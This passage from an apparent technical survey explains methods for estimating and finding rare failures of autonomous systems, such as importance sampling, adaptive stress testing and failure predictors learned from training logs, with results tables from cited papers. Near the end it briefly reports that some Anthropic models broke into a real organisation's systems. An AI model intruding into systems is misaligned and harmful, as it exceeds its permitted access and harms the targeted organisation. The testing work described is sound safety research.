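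A run's weight is a product with one factor for each disturbance, so small mismatches between the proposal and p compound. Suppose a simulated flight uses 1,200 independent, normally distributed noise values, and the proposal shifts each by a tenth of a standard deviation without making failure more likely. The weights then have a mean of 1 but a mean square of e¹², or about 163,000. Dividing the number of runs by this mean square gives the effective sample size, so 100,000 such runs are equivalent to less than one run drawn from p. A few runs carry nearly all the weight, a problem called weight degeneracy.

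Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, give an example with eighty independent yes/no variables, each "yes" with probability 0.1. Failure means that at least 48 are "yes", which has probability 8.10 × 10⁻²⁸. With 50,000 draws for fitting, the cross-entropy method typically gave 3 × 10⁻²⁸ with an apparent error of 30%, but this estimate was actually 63% too low. They then fitted the proposal to failures from a Markov chain similar to the one in subset simulation. These already follow the failure distribution, so the fit needs no weights. With a fifth as many draws for fitting, the estimate was 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸ with an error of 1%.

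If a proposal has the wrong shape, drawing more samples can make a wrong estimate look more certain without correcting it. Suppose a controller balances a pendulum upright while random torques push it, so that it can fall to the left or to the right. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, used cross-entropy to fit a single torque distribution for every step, and the fitted proposal pushed the pendulum in only one direction. Over ten trials, the estimates averaged 54% below the true probability and differed from each other by only about five percentage points. If the two falls are equally likely, missing one of them would explain nearly all of the shortfall.

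In theory the cross-entropy criterion guards against this, because the divergence is infinite if the proposal cannot produce some of the failures. But the tester can only compute it from the runs in the sample, and a failure mode that is absent from the sample has no influence on the fit. The stuck sensor that defeated splitting would disappear in the same way. About five of the first 1,000 runs have a stuck sensor, and almost certainly all five stay at position 1, below the threshold of 3. If the chance of a stuck sensor is one of the fitted parameters, the refit sets it to zero. No later round can then produce one, and the final estimate misses about five-sixths of the failure probability. Splitting, for all its trouble with this fault, at least stayed unbiased. (A defensive mixture, which keeps drawing a fixed share of runs from p, would prevent the zero.)

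The usual remedy for several failure modes is a mixture, a proposal with several peaks, called components. Someone has to choose the number of components, and using more can make the estimate worse. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, tested mixtures on a problem with two random inputs and four failure modes. At the rarest setting in their results table, the mean of 50 estimates was 3.7% off with two components and 58% off with four. Their variant starts with twenty components and uses a penalty in the fit to remove redundant ones. Its mean was 1.5% off, and it needed about three rounds of 1,000 runs, while the other two mixtures needed seven or twelve.

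The "safe" part of the method is a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces extreme disturbances far more often than a bell curve. All the first samples come from it, and its share shrinks as the fit improves. This helped on another problem, where one of three failure modes is easy to overlook. A standard mixture with three components was off by 24%, although its estimates varied by only 7%. The safe variant was off by 8% and varied by 15%, so its spread was a better guide to its error. But none of the test problems had more than twenty random inputs, and Gao and Karniadakis acknowledge that the heavy tail is of little use in high dimensions.

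A yes/no failure signal gives the early rounds little or nothing to fit. The rising threshold avoids this problem but discards 90% or more of the runs in each round. Gao and Karniadakis instead multiply each run's weight by a smooth S-shaped function of its danger score, so that near-misses also influence the fit. They then steepen the curve from round to round until it is practically yes/no again. This still requires a graded danger score, so it doesn't help if the simulator can only return "pass" or "fail".

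### Proposals that depend on the state

The ideal proposal for the walk varies the odds by position. From position i it moves up with probability ⅓·h(i + 1)/h(i), where h is the state risk. This probability is 1 at position 1, where a down-move would end the run safely, 7/9 at position 2, 5/7 at position 3, and almost exactly 2/3 from position 10 upwards. The weight factors along any path from 1 to 20 cancel to h(1)/h(20), which equals P. Every run therefore fails and has weight P, as it would under the failure distribution. A tester who knew the state risk could do perfect importance sampling, just as they could choose perfect levels for splitting. Because the state risk is unknown, testers have to learn an approximation from the search's own runs or from those of a weaker agent that fails more often.

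Delecki and colleagues train the proposal on the search's own runs. The proposal is a small neural network that takes the current state and returns a mean and a covariance for the next disturbance. The algorithm maintains a set of trajectories. In each round, it draws a candidate replacement for each trajectory from the network and accepts it with probability min(1, w′/w), where w′ and w are the weights of the candidate and the old trajectory, each multiplied by a smoothed failure signal. It then trains the network to make the current set more likely. The estimate of P uses the ordinary weights of all the runs drawn.

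The test problems were the pendulum, a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk, a system that warns pilots of other aircraft, and an F-16 autopilot that pulls up before hitting the ground. Each method had 50,000 runs per trial. The table gives the average absolute error over ten trials, as a share of a reference value from ten million plain runs.

| | Pendulum | Crosswalk | Aircraft collision avoidance | F-16 autopilot |
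|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Plain Monte Carlo | 81% | 28% | 54% | 74% |
| Cross-entropy, same proposal in every state | 53% | 22% | 26% | 113% |
| Proposal learned by reinforcement learning | 47% | 41% | 91% | 94% |
| State-dependent proposal | 6% | 9% | 18% | 9% |

The improvement is large, though the smallest errors are hard to interpret. Ten million runs of the pendulum contain only about 196 failures, so the reference value has a standard error of 7%. Failures are also 20 to 70 times as common for the pendulum as for the walk.

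The fitted proposal can help a reviewer understand how a failure happens. For the F-16, it increases the error in the measured roll angle just before the autopilot begins to pull up, which delays the manoeuvre until it is too late. The crosswalk proposal slows the pedestrian, keeping them in front of the car for longer.

### Learned samplers of the failure distribution

Neural bridge sampling combines the stages of splitting with a learned model. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues multiply the probability of each safe run by e^(−βm), where m is the margin by which the run avoided failure. When β is zero, the disturbance model is unchanged. As β grows, the safe runs lose weight until only failures remain. The algorithm raises β in steps, and at each step a Markov chain follows the slope of the danger score to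 move the samples towards the new distribution. Each step keeps a fraction of the total probability left by the previous one. This fraction corresponds to pₖ in splitting, and the algorithm estimates P from the product of these fractions.

The fractions are hard to estimate when neighbouring distributions barely overlap. The "neural" part is a normalizing flow, a reversible network that maps each distribution onto a standard bell curve so that neighbours overlap more. Following the slope requires derivatives, either from the simulator or approximated by a surrogate model that takes less compute to run.

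Sinha and colleagues gave every method the same budget, between 50,000 and 100,000 simulator calls. The table shows their mean-square errors converted to typical errors as a share of P.

| System | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Adaptive splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underpowered car on a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
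| Rocket landing, design 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing agent A | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing agent B | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

A formal proof shows that the hill car's controller succeeds from any starting position in a given range if the car starts at rest, but a small random starting speed was enough to make it fail. Its failure region has a very irregular shape, and splitting did worse there than plain Monte Carlo. The racing agents had nearly identical average rewards, 903 and 899, so an overseer comparing those averages would have had no reason to prefer agent B, but agent A failed badly about 2.6 times as often. The reference values for the two agents rest on only about 50 and 19 failures, and their errors in the table don't include any bias.

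Diffusion models do without derivatives of the simulator. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from examples, and can then turn pure noise into new examples. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, train one to generate disturbance sequences that lead to a requested safety margin. The training loop resembles the cross-entropy method:

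1. Train the model on disturbances drawn from p, together with the safety margins that resulted.
2. Request margins spread evenly between the current threshold and failure, and sample a disturbance sequence for each.
3. Simulate them all and measure the true margins.
4. Lower the threshold so that only the least safe half of the new samples falls below it (30% for the F-16).
5. Retrain on all stored samples from any round that are less safe than the threshold, and repeat until the threshold reaches failure.

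The comparison covered five systems, with up to 100,000 simulations for each method. The baselines were the cross-entropy method with a two-component mixture and adaptive stress testing, in which a reinforcement learner looks for the most likely failure. On a lunar lander with a failure probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, the mixture found no failures. Adaptive stress testing produced failures in 91% of its samples, but they were nearly all alike, and only 3% of a set of 1,000 reference failures had a generated sample close by. For the diffusion model, 67% of samples failed and 88% of the reference failures had a close match. Because the reference failures come from p, the 88% measures coverage of failure probability. Collecting the reference failures took two billion plain runs, or 520 days of processor time.

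On the F-16, with 1,200 noise values per run, the diffusion model's coverage was 98%, compared with 34% for the mixture and 0.2% for adaptive stress testing. Delecki and colleagues do not use the model to estimate P. That would require q(x) for every sample, which a denoising model doesn't readily provide. The lack of an estimate matters less for an overseer who wants to see typical failures than it does for certification.

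The reviewer may also want to know what could go wrong from a given situation. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* trains a model that takes any starting arrangement of two cars at a four-way junction and generates sensor errors that make them collide.

All these methods still simulate every sample. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, July 2026) simulates only a few. It first trains a diffusion model on pairs of inputs and resulting trajectories, then keeps that model fixed. A second network learns a score S that predicts danger. The search samples from the diffusion model's distribution multiplied by e^(βS), which makes high-scoring pairs more common, and simulates one promising candidate at a time. If the candidate is safe, the search uses the result to improve S before the next attempt. It stops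 at the first failure, so it is a falsification method and does not estimate the probability of failure.

Khandait and colleagues prove that the factor e^(βS) makes failures more common exactly when its average is higher over failures than over safe runs. If S scored every failure at least m higher than every safe run, failures would make up at least half of the samples once βm reached ln((1 − P)/P), which is about 13.9 for a failure as rare as the walk's.

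The baseline was FReaK, a falsification tool that approximates the system with a linear model in a higher-dimensional space. On ten requirements for an automatic transmission, FReaK found a violation every time, after one to nine simulations on average. DiffTilt never found a violation for three of them. Two of the three concern gear changes, where many inputs receive the same danger score, so the slope of S doesn't show which way to search. DiffTilt did better on a requirement that five cars in a line always keep their distance. It found a violation after 10 to 18 simulations on average, compared with 110 for FReaK.

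The largest difference was on six manoeuvres with a tractor and trailer, in which "failure" meant reaching a goal position. DiffTilt succeeded in all 60 runs and FReaK in 33. The comparison isn't quite even, because DiffTilt could use a detailed measure of progress towards the goal that FReaK cannot use.

The simulation counts also exclude the 4,000 trajectories used to train DiffTilt's best diffusion models. FReaK needed only about 350 simulations in total, on average, to violate all six car-following requirements. On that system, training a diffusion model would save simulations overall only if the tester reused it for many more requirements.

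## Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses a reinforcement learner to control the environment of the system under test. The learner chooses disturbances, such as gusts, sensor noise and other drivers' moves, and learns by trial and error which ones make the system fail. Christiano's adversary does the same, but the learner in adaptive stress testing also gets more reward for likely disturbances than for unlikely ones. It therefore looks for the most likely failure, whereas splitting and importance sampling estimate how often failures happen.

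The method grew out of tests on prototypes of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the learner one of three rewards at each step:

- If the run has just ended in failure, a fixed bonus R_E.
- If the run has just ended safely, −d, where d is the miss distance.
- Otherwise ln p(x | s), the log-probability of the chosen disturbance x in the current state s.

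Adding log-probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities, so a failing run earns the logarithm of its own probability plus R_E. Every failure earns the same bonus, and the best-paid failure is therefore the most likely one. Once the learner has found a failure, it works only on making it likelier, not on making it worse. (*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) changes the reward so that severity counts too.)

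This argument requires that every failing run score higher than every safe run, however unlikely the failure is. Lee and colleagues require only that the gap between R_E and −d be "sufficiently large". We can calculate how large it must be for the walk. The straight climb to 20 has log-probability −19·ln 3, or −20.9. The best safe run steps down to 0 at once, which has log-probability −0.4 and a miss distance of 19, for a total of −19.4. With R_E = 0, which the definition allows, the learner would do best by ending every run immediately. For the climb to score higher, R_E has to be above about 1.5. If we relabel the line so that it runs from 0 to 1, the miss distance of the same safe run shrinks to 0.95, and R_E has to be above 19.5.

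The necessary bonus thus depends on the units of the danger score and on the probability of a failure that nobody has found yet. In practice, testers pick a very large number. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) sets the reward for a failure at zero and penalizes runs that end safely. The base penalty is 10,000 for a pole-balancing controller and 100,000 for a car at a crosswalk.

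Koren and colleagues recommend a likelihood term proportional to the log-probability, but their crosswalk example uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations a disturbance lies from its mean. For a normal distribution, the log-probability falls with the square of that distance. Ten disturbances of one standard deviation each have the same total distance as one disturbance of ten standard deviations, but they are more than 10¹⁹ times as likely. The likelihood term scores both the same, so the learner may return a failure that is much less likely than the most likely one.

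### Random seeds as actions

Lee and colleagues tested collision-avoidance software that came as a compiled program with a hidden internal state. They could not save and copy that state, as splitting usually requires, or show it to a learner. Instead, they had the learner choose *pseudorandom seeds*, the numbers from which a simulator generates its random draws. From a given state, the same seed always produces the same disturbance, so a list of seeds identifies a state, and the learner can return to it by resetting the simulator and replaying the list. After each step, the simulator returns only the probability of the disturbance, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance.

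The learner is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a planning algorithm that grows a tree of possible decisions. Here each branch is a seed, and each iteration simulates one run from start to finish:

1. Starting from the root, follow the tree. At a node with N earlier visits, add a branch with a new random seed if the node has fewer than k·N^α branches. Otherwise take the branch with the highest value of Q + c·√(ln N/n), where Q is the average reward that followed this branch and n is how often the search has tried it.
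2. On reaching a node that isn't in the tree yet, add it, and finish the run with random seeds.
3. Update Q for every branch along the way. If the run earned more than any before it, store its seeds.

The limit on branches in the first step is called *progressive widening*. Without it, the search would hardly ever try a seed twice, because there are so many possible seeds, and it could not learn which were promising. Lee and colleagues used k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, which allows about 320 branches at the root after 2,000 iterations, an average of about six visits each. A node one level down with six visits has two or three branches. Unless the search concentrates heavily on a few branches, it chooses only the first few disturbances in an encounter of up to 50 steps, and the rest come from random seeds.

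Random seeds draw disturbances from the disturbance model itself, so the remainder is plain Monte Carlo. Even so, when Lee and colleagues ran both methods for the same time on a laptop, tree search found near-collisions and plain Monte Carlo found none. When tree search returns a safe run, the tester can't tell whether no failure was reachable from that starting point or the search missed one.

### Neural networks as adversaries

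In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) replaced the tree search with a neural network that takes the simulator's state as input and outputs the mean of a bell curve, from which the next disturbance is drawn. They tested a simple driving program approaching a crosswalk. They report that the network needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search did, but they multiplied tree search's average step count by 100 because they considered one search too few for confidence in the result.

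| Scenario | One tree search | A hundred tree searches | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian 2 m from the centre of the lane | 4,910,000 | 491,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Pedestrian 4 m from the centre of the lane | 18,500 | 1,850,000 | 800,000 |
| Two pedestrians | 16,100,000 | 1,610,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the second scenario, the easy case where a pedestrian who keeps walking gets hit, the network used about 43 times as many steps as a single tree search, or 43% of the steps of a hundred searches. In the other two scenarios, it used fewer steps than a single tree search.

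In all three scenarios, the network also found collisions that were more likely than the ones tree search found. The network chooses each disturbance separately, while tree search chooses a seed that sets every disturbance in a time step. Tree search therefore can't keep a useful swerve by the pedestrian while setting the sensor noise to zero. Over a long run, small amounts of unnecessary noise add up and make the run less likely.

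Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, restored the main advantage of seeds, which is that the search doesn't need to read the simulator's state. They used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step and takes as input only its own previous disturbance and the starting conditions. One such network can cover a whole range of starting positions and speeds, whereas tree search has to start again for each. They divided the range into 32 regions. The network found a collision in all 32 and tree search in 21, but the network could try many starting points in each region and tree search only the midpoint. At the 32 midpoints, the network found 25 collisions, fewer than the 29 and 30 found by networks trained separately for each midpoint.

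*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) uses a recurrent adversary in a ship simulator built from components whose makers do not disclose how they work. The adversary steers several ships towards one with a collision-avoidance system, and its reward discourages abrupt turns that a real crew would not make. An adversary trained against one version of the system could be adapted to work against another, which should save work when testers have to repeat the search after each repair.

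All these learners benefit from the miss distance. Without it, a learner gets no signal about failure until it causes one by chance, and the likelihood term rewards it for ordinary disturbances, which rarely make a mature system fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) addresses this with Go-Explore, an algorithm that had set records on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which a player must complete a long series of tasks before scoring. The algorithm keeps a pool of partial runs, picks one (preferring those that have earned more reward or that it has seldom tried), replays it, and explores from its end. Like splitting, it explores from states that earlier runs reached, but it doesn't need a danger score to rank them. It found collisions in two crosswalk scenarios where tree search and the earlier neural adversary found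 none.

A second stage starts from a failing run and finds a more probable one. The learner practises first from the run's last step, then from the step before it, and so on back to the start, looking at each point for a more probable path to failure. This stage also improved on the failures found by tree search and the neural adversary.

### Two systems, the same seeds

A developer replacing an old system often wants to know where the new one does worse. Lee and colleagues run two copies of the simulator, one with each system, and feed both the same seeds. They add R_E to the learner's reward if the new system fails and subtract R_E if the old one fails. They also subtract the new system's miss distance if it ends safely, and add the old system's miss distance if it ends safely. The log-probabilities from both simulators count toward the reward as before. Since the pair still takes a seed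 and returns a reward, the tree search needs no changes.

Suppose we compare the walk's controller with a better one that lets the marker drift up only a quarter of the time. Each seed produces a number between 0 and 1, which both controllers use. The original controller's marker moves up if the number is below 1/3, and the better controller's marker moves up if it is below 1/4. If the first number falls between 1/4 and 1/3, the better controller ends safely at 0 while the original's marker rises to 2 and can keep climbing. A search for cases where the better controller fails and the original doesn't would find nothing, because any seed that raises the better controller's marker also raises the original's.

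In practice, one system is seldom safer than another in every case. Lee and colleagues searched for cases where a new collision-avoidance system failed but the one it was to replace did not, and for the reverse, and found both. Once two systems have acted differently, their simulators are in different states, and the same seed may then produce different disturbances. A difference in outcome may therefore come partly from harsher disturbances after that point, and a reviewer should check for this before blaming the system.

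### The most likely failure and all the others

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer argue that the most likely failure is useful partly because its likelihood is an upper bound on that of every other failure. The combined probability of the other failures can still be much higher. On the walk, a perfect search returns the straight climb, whose probability of 3⁻¹⁹ is 0.09% of the total failure probability.

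Asking for more failures hardly helps. The next most likely paths are the 18 that contain a single step down, somewhere between positions 2 and 19, and each has 2/9 the probability of the straight climb. An overseer who reviewed all nineteen paths would have covered 0.45% of the failure probability and seen essentially the same failure nineteen times. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) expect this to happen in general, with all of the top results becoming small variations on the best one after enough training. Delecki and colleagues make the same criticism, and their F-16 comparison supports it, since adaptive stress testing covered 0.2% of the reference failures.

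With continuous disturbances such as wind speed, the number attached to a failure is a probability density rather than a probability, so it depends on the units. Lee and colleagues give a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one near-collision. Switching one speed from feet per second to metres per second would multiply that density by about 3.3 for every time step at which the speed is drawn. Lipkis and Agogino warn that readers can easily mistake such figures for evidence of exceptionally low risk.

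Looking for the most likely failure has an advantage when one short sequence of disturbances causes much of the danger. Both splitting and the cross-entropy method failed on the walk's stuck sensor. If we treat the sticking and the later jump as two disturbances, that sequence has probability 5 × 10⁻⁶, about 5,800 times that of the straight climb, so a perfect search would return it first. Whether a real search finds it depends on how it explores. Random seeds produce it once in 200,000 runs on average, and the miss distance can't guide the search towards it because a stuck marker never leaves 1. A learner that chooses disturbances directly, and begins by trying each option half the time, would cause this failure in about a quarter of its first runs.

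### Failures worth reporting

Many of the first collisions that neural adversaries found were the pedestrian's fault. Any collision counted as a failure, and the most likely way to produce one was often to have a pedestrian walk into the car. Such collisions are useless to the engineers, and they don't meet Christiano's requirement that the agent must have made a bad decision.

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) changes what counts as a failure. It applies Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone obeyed them. A collision counts only if the car broke the rules for more than a chosen fraction of the run, and a run without such a collision scores better the more the car broke them. The car was not at fault in most of the collisions found with the ordinary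 reward, but with the new reward it broke the rules in every collision, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor noise kept it from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

The rules apply to a car only once a collision is close, so they would probably miss a bad decision made earlier. They also depend on assumed reaction times and braking limits, which affect which kinds of failure the search finds.

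To stop the search from repeating itself, Corso and colleagues replaced the fixed reward for failure with one that grows with the distance between the new trajectory and the failures already found. They divide each trajectory into the same number of segments, take the centre of each segment, and average the distances between matching centres. The test had two cars and two pedestrians, and each search returned 25 failures:

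| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | Reward for difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car fails to brake enough for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car follows too closely | 0 | 6 |

The ten additional failures are the ones an engineer could act on. However, the learner now trades some likelihood for novelty, at a rate the tester must choose, so the result is no longer the most likely failure. Corso and colleagues tested the two changes separately and left combining them to later work.

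### From adversary to probability

A tester can use a trained adversary to build a proposal distribution, because the adversary has been trained to cause failures. Lipkis and Agogino first train a network on many starting states to output, for any state, the disturbance most likely to lead to failure. They then sample many new runs. At each step, they draw the disturbance from the original model with probability ε = 0.05, and otherwise from a copy of that model centred on the network's output. They use importance weights to correct the failure count.

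They tested this on a simulated aircraft landing in gusts. A landing fails if the aircraft touches down too far to the left or right of the centre line. The aircraft makes no corrections, so they could calculate the true failure probability, 4.023 × 10⁻¹³. Plain Monte Carlo would produce on average one failure in about 2.5 trillion landings. After 25,000 training runs and ten million sampling runs, their estimate was 3.253 × 10⁻¹³, 19% too low, with a reported standard deviation of 1.378 × 10⁻¹³.

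The true uncertainty is much larger than that. The method shifts the gusts but draws the starting positions from their ordinary distribution. Half of the failure probability comes from landings that begin more than 5.3 standard deviations off the centre line, and ten million draws contain about one such start. Even if the gusts were sampled perfectly, the standard error would be about three times the failure probability. The reported uncertainty is smaller because it comes from a sample that is missing most of these starts. Lipkis and Agogino warn that the method tends to underestimate, particularly when the network is only partly trained, and that it gets worse over longer runs.

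One alternative is to train the proposal for this purpose from the beginning, as *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* does (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022). *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025) instead drops importance weights and uses the adversary only to find a first failure. From that failure it starts a Markov chain like the one in subset simulation, restricted to runs that fail. Starting from a likely failure avoids the many steps the chain might otherwise need to reach one.

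The method estimates the failure probability by running chains on a range of intermediate distributions, much as neural bridge sampling does, and averaging the miss distances to obtain ln P. In the test, a drone drifts up and down at random and fails if it sinks 15 metres in five steps, which has a probability of 9.85 × 10⁻¹². Tree search with seeds found a failure in 100,000 runs. Ten million further runs gave an estimate of about 8.6 × 10⁻¹², which is 13% too low, with a standard error of a factor of 1.8 either way. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates varied about as much as their standard errors implied, but were on average 0.7 standard errors too high.

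Their other example is a drone controller with a programming mistake. The drone has to hover at the centre of a square, and the controller should ignore only very small displacements. A wrong sign makes it ignore any displacement that is nearly equal in both directions, however large, so the drone gets no correction along the two diagonals. Ten million plain runs produced no failure. A neural adversary found one after about 10,000 training runs, without seeing the code, and the Markov chain then produced a large set of failing flights. Nearly all of them leave the square along a diagonal, which would show a reviewer where to look for the mistake. The adversary's bias toward particular diagonals still affected the set somewhat, so the share of failures along each diagonal is less reliable than the overall diagonal pattern.

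## Learning where to search from weaker agents and cheaper simulators

The searches described so far learn from the near-misses or failures of the system under test. A robust agent may produce few of either. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand and recorded only whether it fell. After nearly 300,000 training runs, it fell about once in every 110,000 runs. Fitting a cross-entropy proposal to this agent would require many falls, and therefore far more runs than training took.

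Earlier versions of the humanoid fell much more often, and the training log already contained those falls. Uesato and colleagues use the log as follows:

1. For each training run, record the starting state s, whether the run failed, and which version of the agent was acting. The version consists of how far training had progressed and how much random noise the training algorithm was adding to the agent's actions.
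2. Train a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting state and the version, leaving out the beginning of training, when the agent fails very often.
3. To find a failure of the final agent, draw a batch of starting states from the disturbance model and run the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. Repeat with a new batch until a run fails.

The network estimates state risk, h(s). If its estimates were exact, the quickest search would run the agent repeatedly from the riskiest start. Drawing a new batch of starts each time protects against a predictor whose top choice is actually safe. Running the network takes almost no time compared with a simulation, so the batches can be large, with 1,000 starts for a driving agent and 10,000 for the humanoid.

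### Sampling by the square root of risk

The same prediction can supply a proposal distribution for importance sampling. Here the tester chooses only the starting state and cannot control later randomness, such as noise in the agent's actions. Even a dangerous start may therefore end safely, which changes the ideal proposal.

The importance-sampling estimate averages w(s)·c, where c is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it does not. The mean is always P, so the best proposal is the one that gives w(s)·c the smallest mean square. Since c² = c, and the average of c over runs from s is h(s), the mean square is

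Σ q(s)·w(s)²·h(s) = Σ p(s)²·h(s)/q(s).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at least (Σ p(s)·√h(s))². It reaches that minimum when q(s) is proportional to p(s)·√h(s). If the tester controlled all the randomness, h(s) would be 0 or 1, so √h(s) would equal h(s) and the best proposal would again be the failure distribution.

If every start has some risk, sampling starts in proportion to the risk itself gives an estimate with exactly the same variance as plain Monte Carlo. It produces many more failures, but the occasional failure from a low-risk start has a very large importance weight.

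Suppose the tester can choose where the walk's marker starts but not how it moves. Under the disturbance model, 1% of runs start at 15 and the rest start at 1. The state risk at 15 is 32,767 times the risk at 1, so the best proposal multiplies the odds of starting at 15 rather than 1 by about 181. About 65% of runs then start at 15. With this proposal, an estimate with a 10% error takes about 7,500 runs, compared with 319,000 for plain Monte Carlo.

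The tester draws a start from p and keeps it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. An inaccurate prediction only makes the estimate noisier, unless the predicted risk is zero for a start that can fail.

### Results for driving and the humanoid

The driving agent controls a car in the racing simulator TORCS and fails if it hits a wall. Its starting state is the shape of the track, described by 12 numbers. The humanoid starts in some standing pose and fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. The table shows the average number of runs needed to find one failure. It gives the lowest, median and highest averages across five separately trained agents.

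| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Failure predictor | 3 / 5 / 11 | 19 / 33 / 56 |
| Plain Monte Carlo | 200 / 1,000 / 2,700 | 60,000 / 110,000 / 180,000 |
| Replay of training failures | none found | 9,000 / 10,000 / 220,000 |

To have a 95% chance of seeing a single fall from the median humanoid, plain Monte Carlo would need more runs than training had used. In driving, the predictor reduced the expected time to the first failure from 2.7 hours to 1.1 minutes, plus 5 minutes to train the network. For the humanoid, the time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes of training. Including training, the search was therefore 27 times faster in driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid, much smaller gains than the reduction in runs. Both predictors learned from data that the agents' training had already produced. Making the batches ten times larger further sped up the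 search about twofold.

Replay, a simpler use of the training log, reruns the final agent from every start that caused a failure during training, most recent first. This often worked well for the humanoid, but one of the five agents had learned to handle all of those starts while still failing from others. Replay found nothing for that agent, and the search had to continue with plain Monte Carlo. In driving, the agent had trained on harder tracks than the test's. Fewer than 20 of its training failures were on tracks that the test could produce, and the final agent passed them all.

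The savings were smaller for estimating the failure probability. To come within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time, the predictor needed 750 runs in driving, against 11,000 for plain Monte Carlo, and 15,000 for the humanoid, against 510,000. An estimate has to sample all the important kinds of failure, whereas a search can stop at the first failure. Uesato and colleagues take the reliable estimates as evidence that their method reaches all possible failures, because badly undersampling any of them would make the variance very large. But a factor of three is a loose test of that claim, since an estimate that missed 60% of the failure probability would still pass. The predictor also did better than plain Monte Carlo at stricter tolerances.

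The estimates can also help a developer choose which agent to deploy. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. With plain Monte Carlo, 36 of the 50 had not failed by the end of the evaluation, so they could not be ranked against each other. The predictor identified the weak versions quickly and led to a choice more than three times as robust. Robustness did not rise steadily during training, so deploying the last version would have been a poor choice. To check the ranking, they ran each version 160,000 times, which took 231 days of processor time in total.

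### Whether weak and strong agents fail alike

The method assumes that earlier versions fail in ways related to the final one. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which state risk is a product,

h(s, a) = g(s)·k(a),

where g(s) is the difficulty of the start and k(a) is the overall weakness of version a. If an early version fails r times as often as the final one, the network sees r times as many failures per run and learns g that much faster. It may learn k badly, because the final version hardly ever fails, but this doesn't matter. A constant factor changes neither the ranking of starts nor the proposal, which the tester rescales to add up to 1 anyway.

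This works even when risk isn't an exact product. Suppose an earlier version of the walk's controller let the marker move up with probability 0.4 instead of 1/3. That version fails about 158 times as often from position 1, but only about four times as often from position 15. Both versions rank the positions in the same order, so a search using the earlier version still finds the riskiest start. If the tester builds the square-root proposal from the earlier version's state risk, reaching a 10% error takes about 15,000 runs. That is twice as many as with the correct state risk, but about a twentieth as many as plain Monte Carlo needs.

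Uesato and colleagues concede that the approach is "insufficient" if the final agent's failure modes are nothing like those of the earlier agents. This can happen when a failure requires a skill. A driving agent that has not learned to overtake never crashes while overtaking, so its log records starting behind a slow lorry on an empty road as safe. Once a later version can overtake, a predictor trained on that log steers the search away from states where the later version may crash. Language models may have the same problem. Some of Anthropic's models broke into a real organisation's systems, but a model too weak to do so would leave only harmless transcripts from the same starting state.

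*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how closely the failures are related. It reran thousands of starting configurations from training logs with the final agent. The three agents parked a car, kept a humanoid upright and drove a simulated car called DonkeyCar by camera. The shares below are approximate and calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
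|---|---|---|---|
| Final agent fails where training run failed | 40% | 41% | 62% |
| Final agent fails where training run passed | 0.5% | 4% | 6% |
| Share of final failures where training run had passed | 30% | 57% | 44% |

The final agents were at least nine times as likely to fail from starts where they had failed during training, so the log clearly helps predict failures. But more than half of the humanoid's final failures came from starts that it had passed during training. Some of these reversals must be due to chance or exploration noise, so they don't show that training created new failure modes. A predictor can also still flag such a start if similar ones failed. All three final agents failed in more than 1% of runs, so the table is weak evidence about agents as robust as those Uesato and colleagues tested.

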